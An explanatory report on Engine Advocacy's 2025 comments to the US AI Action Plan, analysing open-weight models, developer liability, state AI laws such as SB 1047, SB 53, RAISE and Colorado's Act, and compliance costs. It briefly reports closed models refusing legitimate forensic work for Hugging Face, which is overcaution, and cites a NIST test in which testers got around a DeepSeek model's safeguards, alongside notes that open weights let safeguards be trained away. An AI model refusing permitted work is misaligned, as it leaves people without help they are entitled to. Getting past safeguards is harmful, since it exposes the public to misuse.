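# Engine Advocacy's March 2025 comment on the US AI Action Plan: open-source models, compliance costs and state AI laws

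## What was Engine asked, and what did it file?

Engine Advocacy is a US non-profit that lobbies for startups. In March 2025 it sent comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was gathering ideas for an AI Action Plan. The Trump administration published that plan, its main statement of AI policy, on July 23, 2025. In a policy agenda also from March 2025, Engine asked the government to support open-source AI, spare startups costly compliance duties and prevent a patchwork of state AI laws.

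### The request for information

The AI Action Plan comes from Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. It gave Trump's technology advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so (Mintz, 2025).

On February 6 the government asked for public comment on the plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025). A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a US agency asks for the public's views before it decides on a policy. It commits the agency to very little; in this case officials promised to take the comments "into consideration". Each institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by March 15. Every response had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse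 its contents without attribution, which makes influence hard to trace. If part of the finished plan resembles something Engine wanted, the wording could have come from Engine, from another group with the same request, or from officials who already agreed.

The request covered chips, data centers, energy use, open-source development, regulation, intellectual property, procurement and export controls, and respondents could add other topics. Its framing already favored lighter regulation, which Engine wanted for startups. The National Science Foundation wrote that the plan should ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and said the Biden order had hampered innovation in this way.

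Mintz reported 8,755 comments in March. The coordination office of the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program collected the comments. NITRD (2025) released them on April 24, posting 10,068 after removing duplicates and non-responsive submissions.

Most of the responses came from individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, used AI to sort them. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 from individuals. More than nine in ten of these were very short, hostile and without policy substance, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright. Organizations sent the 721 submissions that IFP thought most likely to contain real proposals. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the whole set, including 1,129 on infrastructure, 662 on talent and education, and 156 (about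 3%) on open-source AI, the first of Engine's three themes. Some of those 156 were about evaluating the risks of open models.

Engine had larger allies on state AI laws. Just Security reported that Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all asked for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

### Whom Engine speaks for, and who pays for it

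Engine grew out of the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act, a 2011 copyright bill that would have put new legal duties on internet companies. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, a donor's profile of the group, dates its opening in San Francisco to December 2011. The Engine Research Foundation is a charity that does research and public education. Engine Advocacy, whose name is on the AI Action Plan comments, is a separate non-profit that Engine set up to lobby officials directly. Engine's work goes well beyond AI. By late 2026 it was also contesting proposed visa fees and had filed a brief in the copyright litigation involving OpenAI.

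In a joint filing to OSTP, Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship (2023) described Engine as working with "a community of thousands" of high-growth technology startups, which is a looser claim than having thousands of members. Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes work on a smaller scale: a staff of six, profiles of 33 companies and organizations in 19 states, eight founders brought to Washington to press for a federal privacy law, and a letter on the same subject backed by more than 60 startups. Engine clearly talks to founders often, but those in its material are ones it has found and worked with, so their views can't replace a survey of what startups in general want.

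Engine's funding is only partly public. Google lists Engine Advocacy among the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its US public policy team, without giving amounts. Meta lists Engine Advocacy among the third-party groups it worked with in 2025 and says it sometimes supports such groups' events, but does not say it paid Engine. Stand Together, a philanthropic network that includes the Charles Koch Foundation, reported around 2021 that its trust had supported Engine's briefings for congressional staff and research on the startup economy. The annual report also lists a two-year grant from the Kauffman Foundation, due to end in June 2024, for work on founders from underrepresented communities. It describes a joint research project with the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group on both Google's and Meta's lists.

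Google and Meta build large AI models, and both would gain from the limits on developers' liability that Engine favors. A reader should know that before relying on Engine's account of what startups need. It doesn't make Engine's arguments wrong, and a place on Google's list is weak evidence of shared views, since the list includes both the Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress.

### The filing and the agenda behind it

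Engine announced in a single sentence that it had sent OSTP its ideas on "what policymakers should do (and avoid doing)" to help startups grow in AI. The announcement follows a March 10 newsletter on Engine's website, and the comment period closed on March 15, so Engine probably filed that week. The consultation's rules limited comments to 15 pages. The filed text was not available for this report, so its exact date, structure and recommendations could not be confirmed. The arguments examined below come from Engine's *The pro-startup policy agenda to power AI innovation*, released days earlier.

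The agenda is a good but imperfect substitute for the filing. Engine's *Startup News Digest 03/10/25* (2025) presents the agenda and the consultation together and says that the Action Plan should cover the range of issues affecting startups' access to AI. The digest repeats the agenda's points about compliance spending, conflicting rules and developers' liability, so it would be surprising if the filing left those out. It does not mention open-source AI by name, so the inference that the filing covers it is a little weaker, although OSTP had listed open-source development as a topic and it is prominent in Engine's agenda.

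Engine built the agenda around five statements about startups: they need clear rules, build on foundation models, need data, need resources, and can help improve government. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other products are built on. Most startups do not train their own. Many fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller data set for a particular task.

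Engine cites this dependence to argue for open models and for limits on developer liability, meaning a model maker's legal responsibility for harm done by people who use the model. It argues that developers will make fewer models available if they are held liable for what users do.

The other two themes, compliance costs and state AI laws, come under the heading of clear rules. Compliance costs are the money and staff time a company spends on meeting legal rules, and Engine says startups have little of either to spare. It wants regulators to start with existing law and write new rules only for specific harms that existing law does not cover. It also favors voluntary industry standards with safe harbors (legal protection for companies that follow them), and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. When states set different rules for the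 same activity, a company selling nationwide faces a patchwork of requirements. Engine wants one national set of rules instead, "achieved through federal preemption, if necessary".

### Open-source and open-weight

Engine never defines "open-source" in the agenda, and the term has two meanings in this debate. Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to an input. If anyone can download, run and modify those weights, the model is open-weight. Strictly speaking, open-source AI must also come with enough code, information about the training data and legal rights for an outsider to study the system and rebuild it. But people often call any open-weight model open-source.

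With the weights and a suitable license, a startup can fine-tune a model on its customers' documents and run it on its own machines, but the weights alone do not let it find out exactly what the developer trained the model on or repeat the training.

In the same consultation, the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, and its partner the Apereo Foundation asked the government to establish a common definition of open-source AI. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, wrote that software definitions need changing before they fit AI models, and that technical experts were still debating how. The administration finished its plan without settling the definition. The passage quoted in the newsletter Interconnects describes both "open-source and open-weight" models as ones that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify.

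Engine seems to use the looser sense too. It contrasts open models with closed ones and cares mainly about whether startups can build on them, which open weights usually allow. The stricter definition matters more to researchers who want to check how a developer made a model. It would also matter if Congress or a state passed an exemption for "open-source" AI, because many models that startups use might not qualify.

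### Engine's other requests

Much of the agenda has little to do with regulating AI models. To bring in capital, Engine wanted a larger pool of investors, fewer obstacles to selling startups to bigger companies, and permanent status for the federal Small Business Innovation Research grant program. On taxes, it asked for a credit for angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, better treatment of small-business stock, and immediate deduction of research costs. On talent, it asked for training programs, a startup visa, more H-1B visas for skilled workers, a simpler O-1 visa, and a way for foreign science graduates to stay. It wanted policymakers to recognize that training a model on copyrighted material is lawful, and to pass one federal privacy law that would still let startups collect the data they need. It also wanted agencies to publish their data in formats ready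 for AI use, give startups data sets or computing power directly, and make it workable for small companies to sell to the government.

Engine says that money, skilled staff, data and computing power, along with regulation, determine whether a startup can enter the market, so much of its agenda would remain undone even if it got everything it wanted on regulation.

### What Engine had already said in 2023

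Engine had made most of these arguments before. It commented on federal AI accountability policy in June 2023, and in July it and the Center for American Entrepreneurship answered an earlier OSTP request, on national priorities for AI under President Biden. In the July filing, the two groups argued that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than startups, that AI policy should begin with existing law, and that "patchworks" of regulation drain small companies. They opposed mandatory licensing of AI, which they said would give established companies a "regulatory moat", and preferred voluntary audits with a safe harbor for firms that took part.

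The 2023 position on copyright was more specific. The two groups wanted the government to back the view that training on copyrighted works does not infringe copyright at all. They also considered training fair use, but courts decide fair use case by case, and a startup can't easily pay for that litigation.

The emphasis shifted in places between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the groups wanted regulation in proportion to risk, with burdens only on "truly high-risk uses". By 2025 Engine was warning that broad risk categories can put the same duties on a tool that schedules medical appointments as on one that diagnoses disease. The two positions are compatible, since a rule can be proportionate to risk without using broad categories, but Engine had become more wary of the kind of law that states were then considering. The 2023 filing also had a section on how startups use AI to advance equity, which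 the 2025 agenda lacks.

Engine welcomed the Action Plan when it appeared, seeing it as close to its own program. Engine's headline in *Startup News Digest 07/25/25* (2025) was that the plan "echoes startup priorities".

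## Do startups need open-source models, and would liability rules make them scarcer?

Engine argues that startups depend on other companies' models, and that open models make products cheaper to build and give startups more control. It warns that liability would make open models scarcer, and that open-source developers would pull back the most because they have no formal relationship with their users and often don't know who they are. The points about dependence, cost and control are sound, although Engine gives no figure for how many startups depend on open models. The points about liability fit a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 much better than they fit the state laws that followed.

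### What open models offer a startup

Engine made the cost argument most fully in a March 2024 filing to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was studying openness in AI. Engine (2024) wrote that open-source software had helped cut the cost of starting a software company "by multiple orders of magnitude", and expected open AI models to have a similar effect. Computing power is the largest expense in developing AI, and Engine cited an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that some AI startups spend more than 80% of the capital they raise on it. A startup that begins with a finished model doesn't have to pay for the original training.

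The comparison with software is limited because a large AI model needs expensive chips every time someone uses it. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*). At one byte each, the parameters alone fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, reports that hosting Ergo yourself costs more, and that businesses accept this to keep their data in house. A startup short of money would probably rent the model instead. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3 per million output tokens. The license also lets other companies run and redistribute Ergo, so a startup that dislikes Amazon's price or terms may be able to use it elsewhere.

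The argument about control became stronger in 2026. In June, Anthropic released two new models, and the Trump administration issued export control directives over alleged security risks. Engine's *Predictable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* recounts that the models were offline for almost three weeks, which disrupted the organizations using them. A startup running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have lost access to its model.

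It is harder to say how many startups are in this position. In 2024 Engine gave examples of AI startups that monitor the health of bees, detect when an elderly person falls and help people plan vacations, but it did not say which used open models. It wrote that some startups had trained their own models, others licensed them, and others fine-tuned open ones. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that nearly 200 US startups opposed broad restrictions on open-weight models from China in July 2026, saying that losing inexpensive models would raise their development costs. That shows demand for open models, but startups that are happy with closed models had little reason to sign.

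Not all startups need open models, since some could switch to a closed model and pay more. Open models matter most to startups that handle data they can't send to another company, want to change the model itself, or run so many queries that a small difference in price determines whether the product makes money. Other startups benefit if competition from open models holds down what closed developers charge.

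### When would a developer answer for a user's acts?

Engine warns about liability because users often decide what a foundation model does. A company that sells access to a closed model can protect itself without withdrawing the model by watching for misuse, closing accounts and charging enough to cover the risk. A developer that gives its weights away can do none of these, so liability would plausibly discourage open releases more than closed ones.

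How much it would discourage them depends on what makes a developer liable. Three state bills on the largest models give very different answers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to what Engine fears. It defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Very few startups spend that much on fine-tuning.

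Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The same rule would have covered derivatives, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

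If a terrorist had used a released model to build a biological weapon, the attorney general could have sued the developer for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. Liability would have depended on whether the developer took reasonable care, which a court would have judged partly by comparing its precautions with those of similar developers. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, but not weights that others had already downloaded.

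This would still have been harder on open developers, who would have had to take reasonable care over derivatives they could not monitor. But one clause would have helped startups by voiding any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to the model. When a developer escapes liability, somebody else bears the loss, and that could be the startup that built a product on the model. Engine's agenda doesn't discuss this. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

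A year later he signed SB 53, which does not make developers pay for harm that users cause with their models. The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. All developers above the computing threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, only from the large developers, for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking their own plans. A startup doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's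 model unless it uses 10^26 operations itself. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Engine said in its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) that it had urged Governor Hochul to veto the bill. It objected that the bill would make models scarcer, especially open ones, by holding developers liable "for end-user behavior".

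That overstated what the bill did. Under the version introduced in the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" did not count as the developer's doing unless the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed kept the general rule and reworded the exception. Open developers still had some reason to worry, because a court might have had to decide how much a released model contributed to an attack, and they could have done little to prevent misuse after release. But the bill applied to catastrophes, and by default it did not hold developers responsible for other people's acts.

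Most of what Engine opposed has since been removed from the act. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Pressure from the technology industry helped bring about the changes, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

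New York's amended RAISE Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same publication duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the main differences: developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the office that oversees them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue under the act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

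American companies have kept releasing open models since SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence about Engine's prediction, because SB 53 doesn't impose the kind of liability Engine warned about. The law may not even cover these models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations only after about 300 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the law also counts later rounds of training, but a model can be large and useful to startups and still fall below the threshold.

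### Weights cannot be recalled

Engine says that open developers have no control over their users and so should not be liable for them. The main objection to open weights is that these developers know they will lose control, so the decision to release is their last chance to prevent harm. The developer of a closed model that turns out to be dangerous can add safeguards or withdraw it, but anyone who has an open model's weights can keep a copy and train the safeguards away.

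Supporters of open weights accept much of this. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face (which hosts open models) and other companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but reply that closed models also fail and get stolen, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, said it used an open Chinese model to help contain a break-in to its systems because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data, as ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports. This is one case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it shows that a closed model's safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate users.

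A more general reply is that policymakers should look at the added risk, meaning what an open model lets someone do that they could not already do with closed models, search engines or textbooks. The California bills adopted part of this idea. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, including from a smaller AI model that the bill did not cover. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, for information available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend a release by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

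Engine argued in 2024 that the law should regulate how AI is used and treat open and closed systems alike, since using AI to break the law is already illegal. This approach works well for discrimination in lending or hiring, where a regulator can identify the company responsible and penalize it, but badly for a biological attack, where punishing the attacker afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

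The two sides are closer than this suggests. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models and wants stronger testing for those capable of serious harm, with lower-risk ones left available. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from tighter rules on open competitors. Still, rules that covered only models with dangerous capabilities would leave startups with most of the models they use now, since scheduling appointments or sorting invoices doesn't require a model that can help design a weapon.

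### What the AI Action Plan offered

Engine mainly wanted developers to keep releasing models that startups could build on, while some other groups in the 2025 consultation concentrated on how to define open-source AI. The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, supported open models but made modest promises. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It proposed making it easier for startups and academics to buy large amounts of computing power, and continuing a national program that gives researchers access to computing, models and data. It also directed NTIA to bring companies and other groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. It did not propose limiting developers' liability for what users do.

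Soon afterwards, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said in South Korea that the United States was "committed to supporting" open-source and open-weight models. Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) quoted him when it reported OpenAI's decision to release an open model. American companies have since given startups more open models, for reasons of their own. Amazon, for example, says its customers wanted the control that open weights give.

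### Chinese models and the fight over access in 2026

Many of the best open models are Chinese. By December 2025 they seemed to have "caught up or even pulled ahead" compared with models from elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models, and released its weights later that month.

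American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the administration considered procurement limits and security warnings. The Commerce Department had already considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a license.

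Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that such restrictions, like US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, could mean higher prices and less choice at home. It goes too far in saying that people calling for restrictions offer "little to no supporting evidence" of a security threat. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. The result applies to the version tested and doesn't prove that other Chinese models are unsafe, but a startup should test a Chinese model before choosing it.

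*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither banned these models nor put their makers on the Entity List, but Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defense bill would keep models from a list of Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation. A startup that had fine-tuned Kimi for its product could lose the federal government as a customer. Both measures threaten startups' use of open models more immediately than the liability rules Engine warned about in 2025.

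Startups have better American alternatives than they had a year ago. Reflection AI, a US startup, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Ergo followed in December and is much stronger on most of the tests that Amazon (2026) published. Ergo beat Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's internal tests, but Kimi led on eight of the nine public ones. The public results are the better guide for a buyer, since Amazon chose the internal tasks. The best closed models remain well ahead on long assignments. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo 20.5. If Washington restricted Chinese models, many startups could probably move to Ergo, though they would lose some quality and spend time switching. A startup that needs an agent to work alone for long periods would do better with a closed model.

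When Engine responded to the dispute at the end of July, it accepted that the security concerns about Chinese models "have merit" and that export controls, sanctions and import restrictions could be valid tools. It asked for a predictable and accountable process, with responses in proportion to the risk, so that startups would know which models they could build on. It also warned officials against equating distillation with open release, since closed developers use distillation too. This position is more careful than Engine's attack on the RAISE Act, and it has better evidence in the three-week loss of Anthropic's models. A startup that knows about a restriction at the start can choose another model, but replacing one after building a product on it is much more expensive.

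## What do AI rules cost a startup?

California estimated that a startup covered by its new privacy and AI rules could spend three weeks' operating budget on initial compliance. That supports Engine's argument that compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. But many early startups fall outside the rules, and cybersecurity audits made up more than half of the cost in California's first estimate. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect and dropped the duties most likely to be expensive.

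### Why small companies pay more

Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for a company of any size. Someone has to read the rule, decide whether it applies, write the notices and set up the records. A large company spreads that cost over more revenue and often already employs people to do the work. A startup has only a few people, who also have to build the product and find customers. In their 2023 filing, Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship said that a startup which raises its prices to cover the cost will lose customers to larger companies. Engine and CCIA's *Tools to Compete* says that new startups need to raise money sooner if their costs go up before they have any sales.

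Engine has three complaints about how legislators write AI rules. First, it says broad definitions catch harmless tools, and some definitions of AI would even cover calculators and spreadsheets. Second, it says new rules often repeat existing law. Employment discrimination is illegal whether or not an employer uses AI, so Engine says a special law on AI in hiring adds cost without much benefit. Third, it says audits and similar duties can be "prohibitively expensive" for a startup. Engine's March 2025 agenda gives no figures for these costs.

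### The $55,000 monthly budget

Engine usually puts what a startup can afford at $55,000 a month. The figure comes from *The State of the Startup Ecosystem*, which Engine published in April 2021 with the Charles Koch Institute and the research firm Startup Genome. The average seed round, a startup's first formal investment, was $1.2 million in 2018, and startups then took an average of 22 months to raise their next round. Dividing $1.2 million by 22 gives about $54,500 a month. Engine's *2022 Startup Policy Agenda* explains the figure in much the same way.

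The average is high because a few startups raise very large rounds. The median round was $740,000, or about $33,600 a month over 22 months. Startup Genome also excluded rounds below $125,000, and small rounds often go unreported. Engine acknowledged that the many startups without this kind of investment probably have much less to spend. But the calculation also leaves out any money a startup earns from customers.

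The figure is also a 2018 average, so it is a weak guide to what an AI startup raises in 2026. Engine was still using it in 2023, when Jung and Lindfors's *Startups and AI policy* gave it as $655,000 a year, and doesn't appear to have published an update.

### California's estimates

California has published the most detailed official estimates of what such rules cost. In July 2025, its privacy agency adopted regulations on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions, and most of them took effect on January 1, 2026. The rules on automated decisions apply when a company uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment about someone's job, loan, housing, education or healthcare. The company must tell people beforehand, explain how the software works if they ask, and in many cases let them opt out. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with these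 rules on automated decisions.

The rules cover a business that meets any one of three tests listed in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024): it has annual revenue above about $28 million; it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A seed-stage startup that sells scheduling software to dentists would probably meet none of them. A free consumer app could meet the second test with almost no revenue.

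The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that its rules would cover 52,326 businesses, of which between 6,915 and 27,659 are small. The agency evidently had little idea how many small companies the rules would reach. It expects a small business to spend $6,058 to $38,225 at first and then $16,377 a year, and a typical business to spend $6,058 to $65,312 at first. These figures cover the whole package of rules, and the agency gives no separate per-company figure for those on automated decisions.

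*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment for the agency, shows more clearly where the money goes. It estimated how many businesses each rule would cover and what the extra work would cost, mostly in labor. The total was $3.5 billion in the first year, including $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits and $0.8 billion for the rules on automated decisions. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) was therefore using figures that include a good deal of other work when it told startups that the automated-decision rules would cost them "tens of thousands" of dollars, and it left out the thresholds.

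Genest and Williams, economists hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, thought the 2024 assessment was far too low. It counted wages but not health insurance, pensions or payroll taxes, which they said add at least 30%. It left out companies in other states that sell to Californians. It also counted the cost of adding an opt-out to a website, but not the cost of handling the requests or running a human process for everyone who opts out. The missing companies affect only the statewide total, so the other two criticisms matter more to a startup, and both seem fair.

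They objected even more strongly to the estimated benefits. The assessment forecast the cost of cybercrime to California businesses, but it averaged past growth rates incorrectly and then compounded the result. Correcting the error cut the forecast loss for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. With the assessment's other assumptions unchanged, the rules would save about $6 billion that year instead of $66 billion.

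The agency later narrowed the rules by dropping separate triggers for behavioral advertising and for training AI, and it gave companies more time (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025, draft reasons). The privacy group EPIC (2025) had praised the earlier draft as strong. The estimated cost over ten years fell from about $10.8 billion to $4.8 billion. The agency still estimated the benefits at $282 billion, but all of that came from reduced cybercrime, so we can't tell from its figures whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost.

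### How much operating time would that use up?

The table divides California's cost estimates for a small business by the monthly budgets above. It is only an illustration, because the costs date from 2025, the budgets date from 2018, and many seed-stage startups fall outside the rules.

| Official cost for a small business | Days of the average budget ($55,000 a month) | Days of the median budget ($33,600 a month) |
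|---|---|---|
| Initial cost, low estimate: $6,058 | 3 | 5 |
| Initial cost, high estimate: $38,225 | 21 | 35 |
| Continuing cost per year: $16,377 | 9 | 15 |

Losing three weeks is serious for a company with 22 months to prove itself, but it would rarely force the company to close. If the high initial cost and the first annual cost fell in the same year, they would use up almost exactly one month of the average budget.

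The same figures support the fixed-cost argument, because compliance costs rise with company size much more slowly than the money available to pay them. The high initial estimate is nearly 6% of the average startup's yearly budget. For a company with $28 million in revenue, the highest estimate for a typical business is about 0.2% of revenue.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which applied to "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programs, assess the system's impact every year and notify the people affected. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025), businesses with fewer than 50 employees were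 exempt from the risk assessments, and a violation could cost $20,000. Most seed-stage startups would have avoided the assessments, one of the law's most demanding duties, but other duties would still have applied to them.

Governor Polis asked for changes when he signed the Colorado AI Act. In August 2025 the legislature could not agree on any and delayed the law from February to June 2026. One bill would have exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court and the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit. A federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, and Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The original Act never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have cost.

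Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is much lighter, with no annual impact assessments, risk-management programs or general duty of care. A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants must give employers a description of the software's intended uses, known limits and types of training data, tell them about important updates, and keep records for three years. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the software. If it rejects someone, it must explain the software's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and let them ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Most of the work that grows with the number of applicants therefore falls on the employer.

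The replacement also addresses much of Engine's complaint about definitions. It excludes calculators, simple spreadsheets, spell-checkers and routine scheduling. A startup that fine-tunes a general model to rank applicants takes on a developer's duties, but one that uses the model to schedule interviews does not.

The new law has lighter duties for every company instead of a general exemption for small ones, which is closer to what Engine wants. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible and the company didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature funded less than half of one full-time position at the state's Department of Law to carry out the act, so it doesn't seem to expect many cases. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at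 $20,000 per violation, which could still hurt a startup that made the same mistake with many applicants.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned when Polis signed it that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law's cost will also depend on what the attorney general's rules require in an explanation to a rejected applicant.

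Virginia's legislature approved a similar bill, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act (HB 2094), in February 2025, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it. He said it would put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments, a statement Engine reported with approval. The veto shows that Engine's argument carries weight with at least one governor. It isn't evidence of how large the burden would be, and Youngkin's objection would apply to almost any rule that requires paperwork.

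### Does existing law already protect people?

These rules exist for people whom software turns down for a job, a loan or medical care, so the effects on them matter as well as a startup's costs. Consumer Reports, the ACLU of Colorado and other supporters of the 2024 Act said that such people often have "no recourse" when the software relies on wrong or biased information. The sponsors of the 2026 law also argued that people should be able to find out what criteria went into a decision and correct mistakes, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. California's agency lists less discrimination among the benefits of its rules but does not put a dollar value on it.

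Engine is right that discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but an applicant can't easily show that software treated her unfairly if she doesn't know it scored her application. Nor can she easily show that it confused her with someone else, an error that may not count as discrimination. A duty to notify applicants and explain decisions addresses both problems without repeating the ban.

The objection that notices are duplicative is stronger where people already have a right to an explanation. Colorado's law does not require a lender to send a second notice if the one it sends under federal credit law gives the same information. Legislators could copy that approach elsewhere, which would address Engine's objection while still giving job applicants an explanation.

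Rules may also help startups make sales. A hospital or bank has good reason to hesitate before buying from an unknown company, and standard documents on what a product does and where it fails would make the startup easier to compare with an established supplier. Engine replies that companies already have commercial and legal reasons to make products that work. Good companies do, but buyers can't always tell which companies are good. It is uncertain how much startups would benefit, and this argument supports short, standard disclosures much better than it supports expensive audits.

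### Exemptions, safe harbors and sandboxes

Jung and Lindfors, writing for Engine, call thresholds that exempt small companies from compliance costs a "crutch" for strict regulation. They argue that legislators who need an exemption have admitted that the rule is too burdensome, and that a growing startup will eventually face duties that today's large companies took on only much later in their growth.

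This argument is only partly convincing. A rule can be reasonable for a company with 5,000 employees and wasteful for one with five, and a startup that reaches $28 million in revenue can afford a compliance officer. Engine has a stronger case against badly chosen thresholds. California's test of 100,000 consumers measures how many people a company could affect, which makes sense for privacy, but it is a poor measure of what the company can pay. Legislators could require basic notices from every company and phase in expensive duties as revenue grows.

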